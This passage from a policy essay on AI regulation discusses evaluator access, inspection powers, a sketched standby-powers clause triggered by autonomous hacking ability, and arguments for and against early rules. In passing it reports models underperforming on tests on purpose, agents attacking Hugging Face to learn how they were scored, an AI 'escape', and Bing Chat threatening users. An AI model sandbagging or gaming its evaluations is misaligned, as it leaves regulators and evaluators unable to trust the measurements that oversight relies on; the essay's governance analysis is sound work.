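Outside evaluators can already learn a great deal if a company gives them access, but they may not be able to show others the evidence. For its October assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence, but readers had to take those conclusions partly on trust.

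A public inspector with a legal right to the full evidence could act on what trade secrets reveal while keeping them confidential. Baird wants to immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies, while a bipartisan commission works out what else the government should do. Inspection powers would need to cover models in development as well as released ones.

An agency that only collects information cannot stop a dangerous experiment. An inspector could write an accurate report about an escape but, like the federal mine inspectors of the 1940s, have no power to prevent the next one. A small agency also could not properly examine tens of thousands of incidents, so it would need rules about which ones to investigate first. If an inspector's files leaked, competitors or hostile governments could learn how to build the same systems.

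### Standby powers

A legislature enacts standby powers in advance, but they take effect only when a stated condition is met. Wilkinson and colleagues propose standby powers that would let governments in a crisis demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and start international cooperation, subject to court review. They want the trigger defined in advance but do not say when the powers should end.

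For AI, the condition could be a measured ability instead of a disaster. The sketch below uses hacking as an example because evaluators can test it on a practice network without hurting anyone.

| Part of the clause | Sketch |
|---|---|
| Trigger | In tests that the regulator has chosen and kept secret, a model breaks into a well-defended network without human help in at least half its attempts. Unreleased models count. |
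| Who certifies it | Three independent evaluators, whom the regulator appoints and pays, decide by majority within 14 days. If the developer refuses access, they treat the condition as met. |
| Powers | The developer needs a licence to train the model further, use it or release it. The regulator can inspect the company and suspend work for 30 days. The company can appeal to a court, but the order stands meanwhile. |
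| Expiry | The powers lapse after 18 months unless the legislature renews them. The law guarantees a vote on renewal. |

If the clause worked as written, licensing would begin two weeks after the evaluators started work. At METR's rate, a time horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks, compared with 150-fold in 26 months. Companies might also resist the clause less than immediate licensing if they doubted their models would soon meet its condition. But some models might already meet it, and then companies would fight the clause as they would any licensing law.

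Certification would probably cause the most trouble. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of that research is plausibly the cause. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

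METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times extends well below and well above a twofold threshold. The evaluators would probably certify that the condition had been met if the law accepted the best estimate, but they could not if it required near-certainty. The legislature would have to set the standard of proof in the clause itself, or a developer's lawyers would argue about it after the test.

The tests could also fail. A developer might train a model to do badly on them, or the model might underperform on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so largely to learn how they were being scored. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would help. Tests also become too easy. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The regulator would therefore need the authority to replace the tests without a new law.

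The idea of an expiry date comes from Romano, and the guaranteed vote partly answers Coffee's worry that opponents could let a law lapse quietly. Eighteen months would allow five doublings, or 32-fold growth, so legislators should have new evidence by then. Inspection powers should not expire with the rest, because without them legislators would have much less evidence for deciding whether to renew.

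### The case for waiting

Regulating early has drawbacks that are as easy to overlook as the benefits of prevention. If licensing delays an AI system that would have found a treatment for a disease, patients never learn that they could have been treated sooner. Early rules may also burden small developers more, because they have fewer lawyers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. He expects heavier legislation to face a presidential veto.

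Others argue that nobody knows enough to write good rules. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of disaster from highly capable AI are meaningless because no past data exist to check them. They also quote an article in which seventeen researchers ask for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Newsom asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed California's stronger AI bill in 2024.

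A serious objection to detailed rules is that they may target the wrong risks. Many laws identify advanced models by how much computing power or money developers spent on training them, and Casper and colleagues accept that these can be poor measures of risk. A threshold could cover a harmless model and miss a cheaper, more dangerous one. A feared danger can also turn out to be small, as happened with recombinant DNA.

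Casper and colleagues reply that requiring a high standard of evidence can stop governments from getting that evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. Researchers also find some effects easier to measure than others, and much AI research depends on money from the companies that regulation would affect. Five of the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard had industry ties that their article did not disclose. These ties are a reason to check their argument, but they do not refute it.

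The paper separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of knowledge may justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner. Croy's response to the Collingridge dilemma leads to much the same conclusion, since partial ignorance is enough to justify asking for information.

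Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of the second kind. Developers would register their most advanced models, even those kept in-house, record how they would shut a system down, report incidents and let independent assessors examine the risks. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see an edited version. As of February 2025, by the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the measures, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since passed laws on incident reports and safety plans.

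The reply to the case for waiting is strong for registration and incident reports, which cost a large company very little, but weaker for outside assessment, which can delay a project and expose secrets. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, but a regulator cannot assume the same of all 15 measures. They also acknowledge that what governments learn could lead to stricter laws, but answer that people would still have to decide whether the evidence justified those laws.

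The two sides are closer on gathering evidence than on restricting AI. The seventeen researchers also wanted a registry and incident reports, though they did not say what role regulators should have in either. The two sides disagree mainly over whether companies should have to take part. The recombinant DNA case supports requiring participation, because the NIH could relax its rules with some confidence after researchers had worked under them for a few years. Nobody outside the AI companies has a comparable record of their experiments.
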